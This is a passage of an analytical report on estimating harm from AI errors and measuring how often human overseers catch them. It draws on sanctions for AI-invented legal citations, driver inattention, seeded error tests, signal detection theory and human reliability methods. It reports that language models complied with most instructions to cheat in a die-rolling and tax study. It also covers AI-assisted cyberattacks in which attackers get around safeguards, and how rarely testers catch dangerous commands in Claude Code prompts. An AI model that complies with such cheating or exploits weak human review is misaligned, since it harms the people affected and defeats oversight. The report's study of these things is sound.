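The typical fine has risen much less, if at all. The lawyers in *Mata* paid $5,000. The median is $3,000 among the 158 American lawyer entries with a recorded sum, and the other 429 have none. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers and none on a third who had received the brief at the last minute (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). But the largest sum is $110,204.38, and some penalties go beyond fines. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, and a Massachusetts judge upheld an order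 removing a lawyer from a case (Muyskens, 2026, *Atty Can't Duck Sanctions Over Alleged AI Fake Citations*). For most lawyers, the risk to their reputation and their right to practise probably matters more than the fine, so an analyst who entered only $3,000 as the loss would underestimate their reason to check.

The counts may be rising because more lawyers are using AI or because judges are getting better at spotting errors, so the rise doesn't show that sanctions don't work. Nobody knows how many filings use AI or how many false citations go unnoticed, so we can't calculate a failure rate or a catch rate from the database. Some individual cases are evidence against simple deterrence. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports that in a New York case involving a company called LiveVideo, the plaintiff's response to a motion for sanctions itself contained invented citations.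 That plaintiff had a long record of abusive litigation, though, and is a poor guide to how ordinary lawyers respond.

People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. They risk losing their own cases, so bearing the loss evidently doesn't guarantee that users will check a model's output. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) suggests that some of them don't understand that a model can invent a case. In the checking rule, the model failure rate they perceive is close to zero. A clear warning on the court's filing form might get more of them to check than a larger fine would, while a lawyer who already knows the risk is more likely to respond to the fine.

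### Drivers using partial automation

Drivers of partly automated cars also have a lot to lose. The car controls its speed and keeps to its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has run several studies of whether drivers do this.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people for four weeks as they drove Volvos with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel when using the system than when driving manually. In two of the three groups this behavior became more common over the month, and in the third it was common from the start. According to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*,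 drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the system. Drivers may turn on Pilot Assist mainly on easy roads, which would explain some of the difference from manual driving, but wouldn't so easily explain the increase over time. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) had already reported a similar decline in attention. After weeks of uneventful trips, drivers may well come to believe that the car rarely needs help.

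In a second study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. The car monitored their attention by detecting force on the steering wheel. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they drove over 19,300 km with the system on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

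Nudging the wheel only showed that the driver had noticed the warning, though a log of these responses would look like excellent oversight. In the Colorado Department of Transportation's copy of the findings, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, IIHS president David Harkey argues that the cars were training people to respond this way. The same problem arises when an office system asks a reviewer to tick a box after each document, so an estimate shouldn't use the share of boxes ticked as a catch rate.

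Design can make it less of a burden for users to stay attentive. Some partial driving automation lets the driver make small steering corrections without turning it off. In a survey reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people whose cars worked this way were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These are only stated intentions, so the effect on actual driving could be smaller.

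### When the user benefits from the error

When the user profits from a failure instead of losing by it, the loss in the checking rule becomes negative, and no failure rate is high enough to make checking worthwhile. For example, an employee whose software overstates their expenses gains by leaving the mistake alone. The user may even ask for the harmful output, which then results from the instructions as well as the model.

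*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report for them, instructing it in one of three ways.

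| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People were more likely to ask for a lie when they could do so less explicitly. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. The measure of dishonesty differed slightly between conditions, because setting the dial even one notch away from "maximize accuracy" counted as partial cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

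Plain-language instructions had a weaker effect. When 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more. In this game and a later one about tax, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents who were told to cheat fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 60% to 95% of the time. An employer who replaces staff with a model may therefore remove an unwritten check, because some of the staff would have refused to cheat.

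The tax game made the harm to others more explicit. Participants earned money and had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers also tested warnings in the models' instructions. An explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. General reminders about honesty worked less well, which is a problem for developers because they can't foresee every way of cheating.

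These experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later models may comply at different rates. The stakes were only a few cents, and nobody risked punishment. The findings about people are more useful for an estimate than the exact percentages. If an operator lets staff set a goal such as "maximise approvals" and pays them for the result, an analyst should assume more harmful requests than if staff had to write out each rule. Someone who doesn't share in the gain should do the checking.

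### Estimating deliberate misuse

For criminals, the harm is the purpose, so the estimate needs different inputs. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that show how to build one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide the risk from each type of attack into four factors:

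expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Incentives affect all four factors. When attacks take less money or effort, more people attempt them and each person can try more often. A larger possible reward makes bigger targets worth the effort. Because the factors multiply, expected harm would be about five times as high if AI raised each one by half. Even a low success rate can be dangerous when attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker who succeeds 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

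The researchers built nine scenarios, ranging from amateur phishing (tricking people by email) to espionage by states. They first used past incidents and expert advice to estimate each scenario as if the attackers had no significant help from AI. They then split each attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the network, all of which had to succeed. If an attack has five independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 33% of the time. Raising each step to 90% increases that to 59%, so a little help at every step can nearly double an attacker's success rate.

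Murray and colleagues estimated how much AI would change the factors by asking experts to link the factors to scores on two tests of hacking ability. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then revised their numbers. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates for the other scenarios. The researchers gave each input a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a range of possible totals.

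In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. The team had chosen scenarios in which it expected AI to make a difference, so this proportion can't be applied to cyberattacks in general. The models also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by using a modified open model. A developer whose safeguards work could reasonably enter a lower figure, but would need evidence of how often determined attackers get past them.

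Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance that an attack would succeed. The language models tended to give lower estimates of these quantities than the human experts, so replacing people with simulated experts could make the risk look smaller. Testing a model's hacking skill more thoroughly would do little to help analysts estimate how many people will decide to attack. They need evidence about the attackers, such as police records, reports from security companies and the prices criminals pay for tools and stolen passwords.

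## Measuring how often an overseer catches an error

The checking rule in the previous section uses the chance that a check works, which the examples there assumed was 80%. An operator can't get the real figure from ordinary records, because they show which outputs overseers approved or rejected but not how many of the approved ones were wrong. Many operators rely on human checks without knowing this figure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

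To measure a catch rate, someone has to know in advance which outputs are bad. One method, the seeded test, places known errors in an overseer's normal work. Interpreting the results takes a little theory, because overseers who miss the same number of errors may need different kinds of help.

### Sensitivity and criterion

An overseer may be unable to tell a bad output from a good one, or may have doubts about a bad output and let it through anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, measures these two problems separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI.

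The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of bad outputs the overseer objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of good outputs they object to. If every objection stops the harm, the hit rate equals the catch rate for checked outputs.

Each output makes the overseer suspicious to some degree. Bad outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the amount varies, so some good outputs look worse than some bad ones. The overseer objects whenever suspicion passes a cut-off known as the criterion, c. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion that bad and good outputs arouse, in standard deviations. Analysts calculate both from the two rates:

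d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Most spreadsheets have a function for it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of someone with a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2 and c is −0.5.

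A d′ of zero means the overseer objects to good and bad outputs equally often. A negative c means they object readily, and a positive c means they object only on strong evidence. Some studies use the opposite sign. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a negative value describes someone who tends to accept what the AI recommends.

Low sensitivity and a high criterion have different remedies. Overseers with low sensitivity need better evidence or more skill. Overseers with good sensitivity but a high criterion can already recognise the errors, so the operator should make it easier or safer for them to object. A doctor who knows that a NarxCare score is too high but is afraid to prescribe against it has the second problem. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has changed rather than because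 they have become worse at seeing faults.

The hit rate alone can't distinguish these cases. The measures researchers use most often, such as accuracy and agreement with the AI, can't either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticises them for hiding changes in how much evidence people require.

The formulas assume that suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for good and bad outputs. An analyst can check this assumption if overseers also rate their suspicion, say from one to six, but not if the test records only "approve" or "object".

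### Why an approval rate doesn't reveal the catch rate

If p is the share of outputs that are bad, then:

approval rate = 1 − [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

When errors are rare, the hit rate has almost no effect on the result. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and two overseers each approve 97% of the outputs they see, the same rate at which Claude Code's users approve its permission prompts.

| | Careful overseer | Careless overseer |
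|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The careless overseer objects almost at random and lets through nine and a half times as many errors, but a manager who compared approval rates would see no difference. Accuracy is no better as a measure, because someone who approved every output without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time.

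### Why people miss rare errors

An overseer who weighs costs should object less readily when errors are rare. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff. If correct decisions cost nothing, it works out as:

best c = (1 ÷ d′) × ln[(1 − p) ÷ p × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

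The table applies this to an overseer with a d′ of 2.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Equal | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 20 times | 58% | 4% |
| 1% | 99 times | 84% | 16% |

The overseer is equally skilled in every row. For an overseer who minds misses and false alarms equally, the optimal catch rate drops from 84% to 10% when bad outputs fall from half of the total to 1%. The optimal rate depends on how much the overseer personally minds each kind of error. A reviewer whose manager complains about delays, and who never hears about missed errors, may well mind a false alarm more than a miss.

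The same tendency appears in experiments, though it is less extreme. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did.

The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six radiologists found seven, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight, so most of these cancers were visible to someone who expected to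 see one.

The criterion and sensitivity can be calculated from the published rates. The criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, and sensitivity fell from 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, the fall in sensitivity could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, yet they missed more cancers there.

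### Running a seeded test

The mammogram study is a good model for an operator that wants to test its own overseers. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on business accountability, recommends such a test to any executive who counts human review as a safeguard. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose realistic errors. The best source is the system's own past failures, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, including subtle ones and omissions. A specialist who won't take part in the test should confirm that each error is harmful and that an overseer could find it with the information they normally have. Evans and colleagues used cancers that biopsies had confirmed, and some that other radiologists had missed a year or two before the diagnosis.

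2. Place the errors in normal work, slowly enough that overseers don't start to expect them. Evans and colleagues took nine months to insert their 100 cases, which raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The operator should add some outputs known to be good, because it needs them to measure false alarms.

3. Blind the overseers. They can agree in advance to occasional tests without learning when a test will happen or what it will contain. The seeded cases need plausible names, dates and file details. Afterwards, the operator should ask whether anyone recognised one. None of the radiologists reported doing so.

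4. Make sure that a missed error can't hurt anyone. The hospital's staff blocked the invented patients from receiving an official report, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal finding.

5. Count catches and false alarms by a rule written in advance. An objection should count as a catch only if it would have stopped the harm. A reviewer who rejects a report because of its formatting hasn't caught the wrong dose in it. The operator should also record the type of error, the overseer, and how long they had been working.

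6. Report an interval as well as the catch rate. With n seeded errors, a 95% interval is approximately:

catch rate ± 1.96 × √[catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ n]

Suppose overseers catch 130 of 200 seeded errors and object to 12 of 200 good outputs. Their catch rate is 65%, with an interval of about 58% to 72%, and their false-alarm rate is 6%. The resulting d′ of 1.9 means they can tell good outputs from bad fairly well, and the c of 0.6 means they are reluctant to object. The operator should therefore find out what discourages them from objecting before paying for training.

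The simple formula works badly when there are only a few misses, and the Wilson interval is a better choice. If overseers catch 45 of 50 errors, the observed miss rate is 10%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the true harm could be twice the estimate. If they catch all 50, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The interval should also be wider when a few people did all the checking, because one careless reviewer can account for many of the misses.

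A test in an overseer's first week may overstate how often they will catch errors later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports from Spatola's own research that people came to depend more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing users after repeated exposure. The article gives no figures, so an analyst can't use it to decide how much to adjust an estimate, but an operator can easily repeat a test after a few months.

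Seeded tests take time and money. Langer, Lazar and Baum's *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts them with checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective. Overseers who know about the tests may check more carefully, in which case the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue.

### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

Anthropic published a large seeded test of Claude Code's permission prompts in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving the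 command did not run it.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% interval calculated from these counts is about 11.5% to 15.7%. With so many testers, chance adds little uncertainty. It is less certain how well the test represents ordinary work.

The catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% once a tester had seen 50 or more prompts. An average over short sessions would therefore be too high for long ones. For example, if dangerous commands are equally likely at any point in a 200-prompt session, a catch rate of 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for the rest averages out to 8%.

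This fall may have occurred because testers became less attentive with each prompt, or because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through quickly. Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random, which would help to separate the two explanations. It also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate whether their sensitivity fell or their criterion rose.

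The testers were probably less careful than developers at work, because they were in a test environment and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted the code, which wasn't their own. But the commands should have been easier to catch, because they were clearly dangerous, while many real failures are subtle, and because the testers knew they were being evaluated. The true rate for working developers could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

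Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that people catch little, just as it had one in its figures on users' settings. The company's automated checker missed only six of the 143 commands that people caught. Until an independent group repeats the experiment, which would be fairly cheap, an analyst should give Anthropic's figure less weight than its narrow interval suggests.

The figure covers only commands that people were asked about. If dangerous commands are equally common in the quarter of sessions that begin with the prompts bypassed, the overall catch rate is about 10%.

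### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors in a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November. Each of the 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, each with a visual display, and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

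The researchers had actually set the AI's answers themselves. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, and the AI was right on 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, the display and the sound also came from different recordings, which gave the doctors an extra clue that something was badly wrong.

The overseers' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by accepting every AI answer, so their corrections did more harm than good. In the other three blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than unassisted doctors.

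The last block works like a seeded test in which every output is bad, because a doctor could be right only by contradicting the AI. Doctors caught 58% of the errors. There were only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have caught 50%, which makes the 58% less impressive than it looks beside the 13.6% in Anthropic's test.

Few of the 48 doctors realised that the system had failed. Six mentioned a decline without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Someone counting the AI's errors would have noticed far sooner, but the doctors had no correct answers to compare with the AI's.

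The study also tested a popular remedy, which is to have doctors classify each sound before they see the AI's answer, so that the answer won't shape their first impression. Half of the doctors did this and could then revise their view. The remedy didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first.

The answers the doctors gave before seeing the AI's help to explain why. These stayed equally accurate throughout, so the doctors could still hear the difference, but in the later blocks they abandoned some correct answers to agree with the faulty system. Their confidence in their own judgement fell before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the doctors to doubt themselves.

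An operator could make better use of those first answers by keeping them. If the doctor and the AI disagree, the case can go to another reader. A sudden rise in disagreements would also reveal a malfunction that no individual doctor had noticed. *Beyond AI advice* likewise favours combining independent human and AI judgements over showing people the AI's advice.

The study was small and took place in a laboratory, where the doctors had no patient to examine. The AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems do. Its failures always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice may have affected the later blocks. Experience made no detectable difference, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

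Older research on automation bias produced similar figures. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, ran three experiments on how people reason when a chatbot is available (*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for part of a task, as when someone uses a calculator but still works out which sum to do.

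Participants solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Each puzzle came with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but had no clear effect on how selectively they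 followed the chatbot.

The third experiment tested a way to improve participants' checking. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so their sensitivity had improved, not just their tendency to reject answers. Because the group received both money and feedback, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

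Even the better group accepted most of the wrong answers. But an analyst should be careful about using 20% or 42% to estimate how often overseers catch errors at work. The chatbot's wrong answers were unusually hard to reject because they were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. The people who consulted it may also have already been stuck. The study is a preprint, and most overseers know more about their field than these participants knew about logic puzzles.

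Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to an AI can be sensible when it is usually right. Participants could not have known at the start that this one was wrong half the time. But a 50% failure rate should be easy to learn with feedback, and participants who received feedback still followed wrong answers more often than they rejected them. An overseer would have far less reason to be suspicious of a real system with a much lower failure rate.

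### What the better results have in common

The rates below differ widely, partly because the tasks differ. In a task with two possible answers, for example, an overseer who guesses catches half of the errors.

| Test | Who checked | How often there was something to catch | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | Breast radiologists | 50% of scans | 88% |
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | Breast radiologists | About 1% of scans | 70% |
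| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | Doctors and final-year students | Every answer | 58% |
| Shaw and Nave, with pay and feedback | Online participants | About half of answers | 42% |
| Shaw and Nave, control group | Online participants | About half of answers | 20% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |

The radiologists' 70%, with an interval of roughly 57% to 83%, is the most encouraging result from ordinary work. But it measures how well they read scans, not how well they correct an AI. Detection software had marked the images, but the radiologists had to reach their own conclusion about each one.

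How often errors occurred can't explain the ranking, since the radiologists in the clinic had very few cancers to find. They had other advantages: they knew what a cancer looks like, the evidence was in the image, they had 5 to 30 years of experience, and finding cancers was their whole job. Each prompt interrupted Anthropic's testers while they were doing a different job.

Knowing what to look for seems to matter a lot. In the maze experiments described in the previous section, none of the 15 people who saw the AI's mistakes marked in blue accepted a wrong route. By contrast, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault, so they missed defects that produced no visible sign, but they were still confident.

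General knowledge about AI may not be enough for an overseer to catch its errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to spot their errors were still swayed by ChatGPT's mistakes in a diagnostic test. But the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced this effect without eliminating it.

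None of these studies varied the evidence, expertise, rewards and frequency of errors together, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the catch rate. The studies all show that people's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. The chatbot raised confidence when half of its answers were wrong, so an analyst shouldn't use overseers' own estimates of how many errors they catch as a catch rate.

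### Carrying a laboratory rate to the workplace

An operator that hasn't run its own test has to use a catch rate from someone else's test. The analyst should compare the two settings on the type of error, its frequency, the stakes and the overseers' expertise, then adjust the rate for differences where evidence supports an adjustment and widen the range for any other differences.

An overseer's average catch rate depends on the mix of error types. Suppose overseers in a laboratory catch 80% of wrong statements and 30% of omissions, and omissions make up a tenth of the errors planted in the test. Their overall catch rate is 75%. If omissions make up half of the errors at the operator's workplace, the same overseers will catch 55% of the errors there.

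The rate at which an overseer catches omissions should be measured separately from the rate for inserted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than missing ones. The proposed explanation is that a reviewer has to think of an item before noticing that it's missing. That could apply to people too, although the experiment tested only models. The same paper cites a study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an expert has found every error.

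Laboratory tests usually contain far more errors than ordinary work, so their catch rates are likely to be too high. The two search studies give a rough correction. When targets fell from half of the images to about 1%, z(H) dropped by 0.65 in the mammogram study and 0.95 in the laboratory search task. A laboratory catch rate of 90% has a z of 1.28, so subtracting those drops and converting back gives a rate of 63% to 74% in ordinary work. The range should be wider for text or code, because both studies used images. For errors much rarer than 1%, the analyst should assume a lower rate still.

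An overseer's personal stakes can raise or lower the rate at which they catch errors. People in experiments rarely lose anything by missing an error, and Shaw and Nave's participants did better when they were paid for accuracy, so a professional with a reputation to protect may catch more than a laboratory volunteer. But volunteers also risk nothing by objecting, so the rate could be lower in workplaces where an objection annoys a manager or exposes the overseer to punishment. The analyst should check the map of gains and losses before deciding which way to adjust.

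Experts should catch an error more often when their expertise is relevant to it. A cardiologist may be no better than a junior doctor at noticing that software has stopped working properly. Experts can also lose some of their skill after months of relying on a system, so a detection rate measured before they started using it may no longer be accurate.

A company might want a catch rate for its own developers, who approve Claude Code's commands by hand. Anthropic's 13.6% comes from a very similar type of task. The developers have more at stake than the testers had, but the dangerous commands they see are likely to be rarer and less obvious, and their sessions may be longer. The company could reasonably use a range from 5%, the testers' rate late in a session, to 30%, which would apply if the higher stakes slightly more than doubled the 13.6%. The analyst should label the upper figure as a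 judgement.

That wide range makes little difference to the estimated harm. Between 70% and 95% of dangerous commands get through, so the highest estimate is only about 1.4 times the lowest. If a hospital instead borrows a range of 70% to 95% for its catch rate, its miss rate could be from 5% to 30%, and its highest estimate is six times its lowest. A seeded test is therefore most valuable to operators that believe their overseers catch most errors.

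## Adjusting for workload, training and time pressure

A seeded test measures the catch rate under the conditions during the test. An operator may also need to know the rate under conditions it can't test directly, such as a real emergency, next year's smaller team, or a system not yet in use. Sometimes the operator can imitate those conditions, for example by giving reviewers half the usual time for a batch of seeded cases. Otherwise the analyst has to adjust a rate measured under other conditions.

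Some adjustments need only arithmetic. If reviewers who used to read all the outputs now have time for only three-quarters of them, the catch rate falls by a quarter. The effect is harder to estimate if reviewers instead rush through all the outputs.

### Human reliability analysis

Engineers have faced this problem with control-room staff since the 1970s. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating the probability that a person fails at a given task. Most start with an error probability for normal conditions, then raise or lower it for performance-shaping factors, which are working conditions such as time pressure, training or the quality of a display.

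The field developed in the nuclear industry. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) notes that a 1975 US reactor safety study already included operators' mistakes in its accident calculations. Interest increased after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the partial meltdown there to operator error and unclear signals on the control panel.

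THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (1983), breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and takes the probability of error at each step from a handbook. It also has rules for errors that tend to occur together. HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (1986), is quicker because the analyst rates the task as a whole. They pick a task type from a short list, each with a base probability of error, and multiply that probability for each "error-producing condition" present. A shortage of time can multiply it by up to 11. An analyst who thinks the shortage has 40% of its full effect multiplies by 1 + 0.4 × (11 − 1), or 5.

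SPAR-H (2005), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is simpler still. It has two base error probabilities, 0.01 for a diagnosis (working out what is going on) and 0.001 for an action, and eight performance-shaping factors. In IDHEAS, the commission's newest method, analysts identify which mental process could fail, such as noticing information or understanding it. Wen counts 20 factors in its data, including interruptions and mental fatigue. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes a version that NRC staff developed for assessing particular events.

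### A SPAR-H calculation

Suppose a reviewer has to work out whether an AI system's recommendation is wrong. In SPAR-H this is a diagnosis, so the base error probability is 0.01. The reviewer has barely adequate time (×10), a poor interface (×10) and high stress (×2), which are the multipliers in NRC's manual. Together they come to 200. But 0.01 × 200 is 2, and no probability can be higher than 1. When three or more factors are worse than normal, the manual therefore calls for an adjusted formula, where M is the product of the multipliers:

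error probability = base × M ÷ [base × (M − 1) + 1]

Here the formula gives an error probability of 0.01 × 200 ÷ (0.01 × 199 + 1), or about 0.67, so the reviewer would catch only about 33% of errors. The formula multiplies the odds of an error by 200, from 1:99 to about 2:1.

The analyst can then see what each improvement would be worth.

| Conditions | M | Error probability | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
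| All three problems | 200 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Stress returns to normal | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Reviewer gets enough time | 20 | 0.17 | 83% |
| Operator fixes the interface | 20 | 0.17 | 83% |
| No problems | 1 | 0.01 | 99% |

The table uses the adjusted formula in every row. Under the manual's rule, an analyst would multiply the factors directly when only two are bad. Removing the reviewer's stress would then raise the estimated probability of failure to 0.01 × 100 = 1, or certain failure, even though working conditions had improved.

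The SPAR-H multipliers are also less well supported than they appear. Boring and Blackman, at Idaho National Laboratory, traced their origins and could link most of them to THERP, so an analyst who gets similar answers from SPAR-H and THERP doesn't have two independent estimates.

An operator that has run a seeded test can replace the 0.01 with its own miss rate. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of errors in a normal week, and the operator wants to estimate how many they will miss in a rush. With SPAR-H's ×10 multiplier for barely adequate time, the formula gives a miss rate of 53%. With a milder ×2, it gives 18%. The analyst could enter a catch rate of 47% to 82% and label it as a judgement. This approach keeps the operator's measured miss rate, but it is an improvised use of the formula, because the manual supplies its multipliers for its own base probabilities.

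### Why the tables may not fit AI oversight

The nuclear methods are for trained staff who follow written procedures and have alarms that signal faults. When a pump fails, the crew has to work out what happened and what to do. Someone overseeing an AI system often has to notice the problem first, and the error may look like good work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests, and that an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) would do what its plan described. An agent also produces reasoning, plans and tool requests faster than its user can read them. A rating of "poor interface" hardly describes that problem, since a clearer screen wouldn't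 give the user more time to read.

The base probability looks wrong too. In the previous section's mammogram study, experienced radiologists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary work, yet reaching that rate from SPAR-H's base of 1% takes a combined multiplier of about 42. For Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands, the multiplier would have to be more than 600. A wrong base probability is a more plausible explanation than working conditions that terrible.

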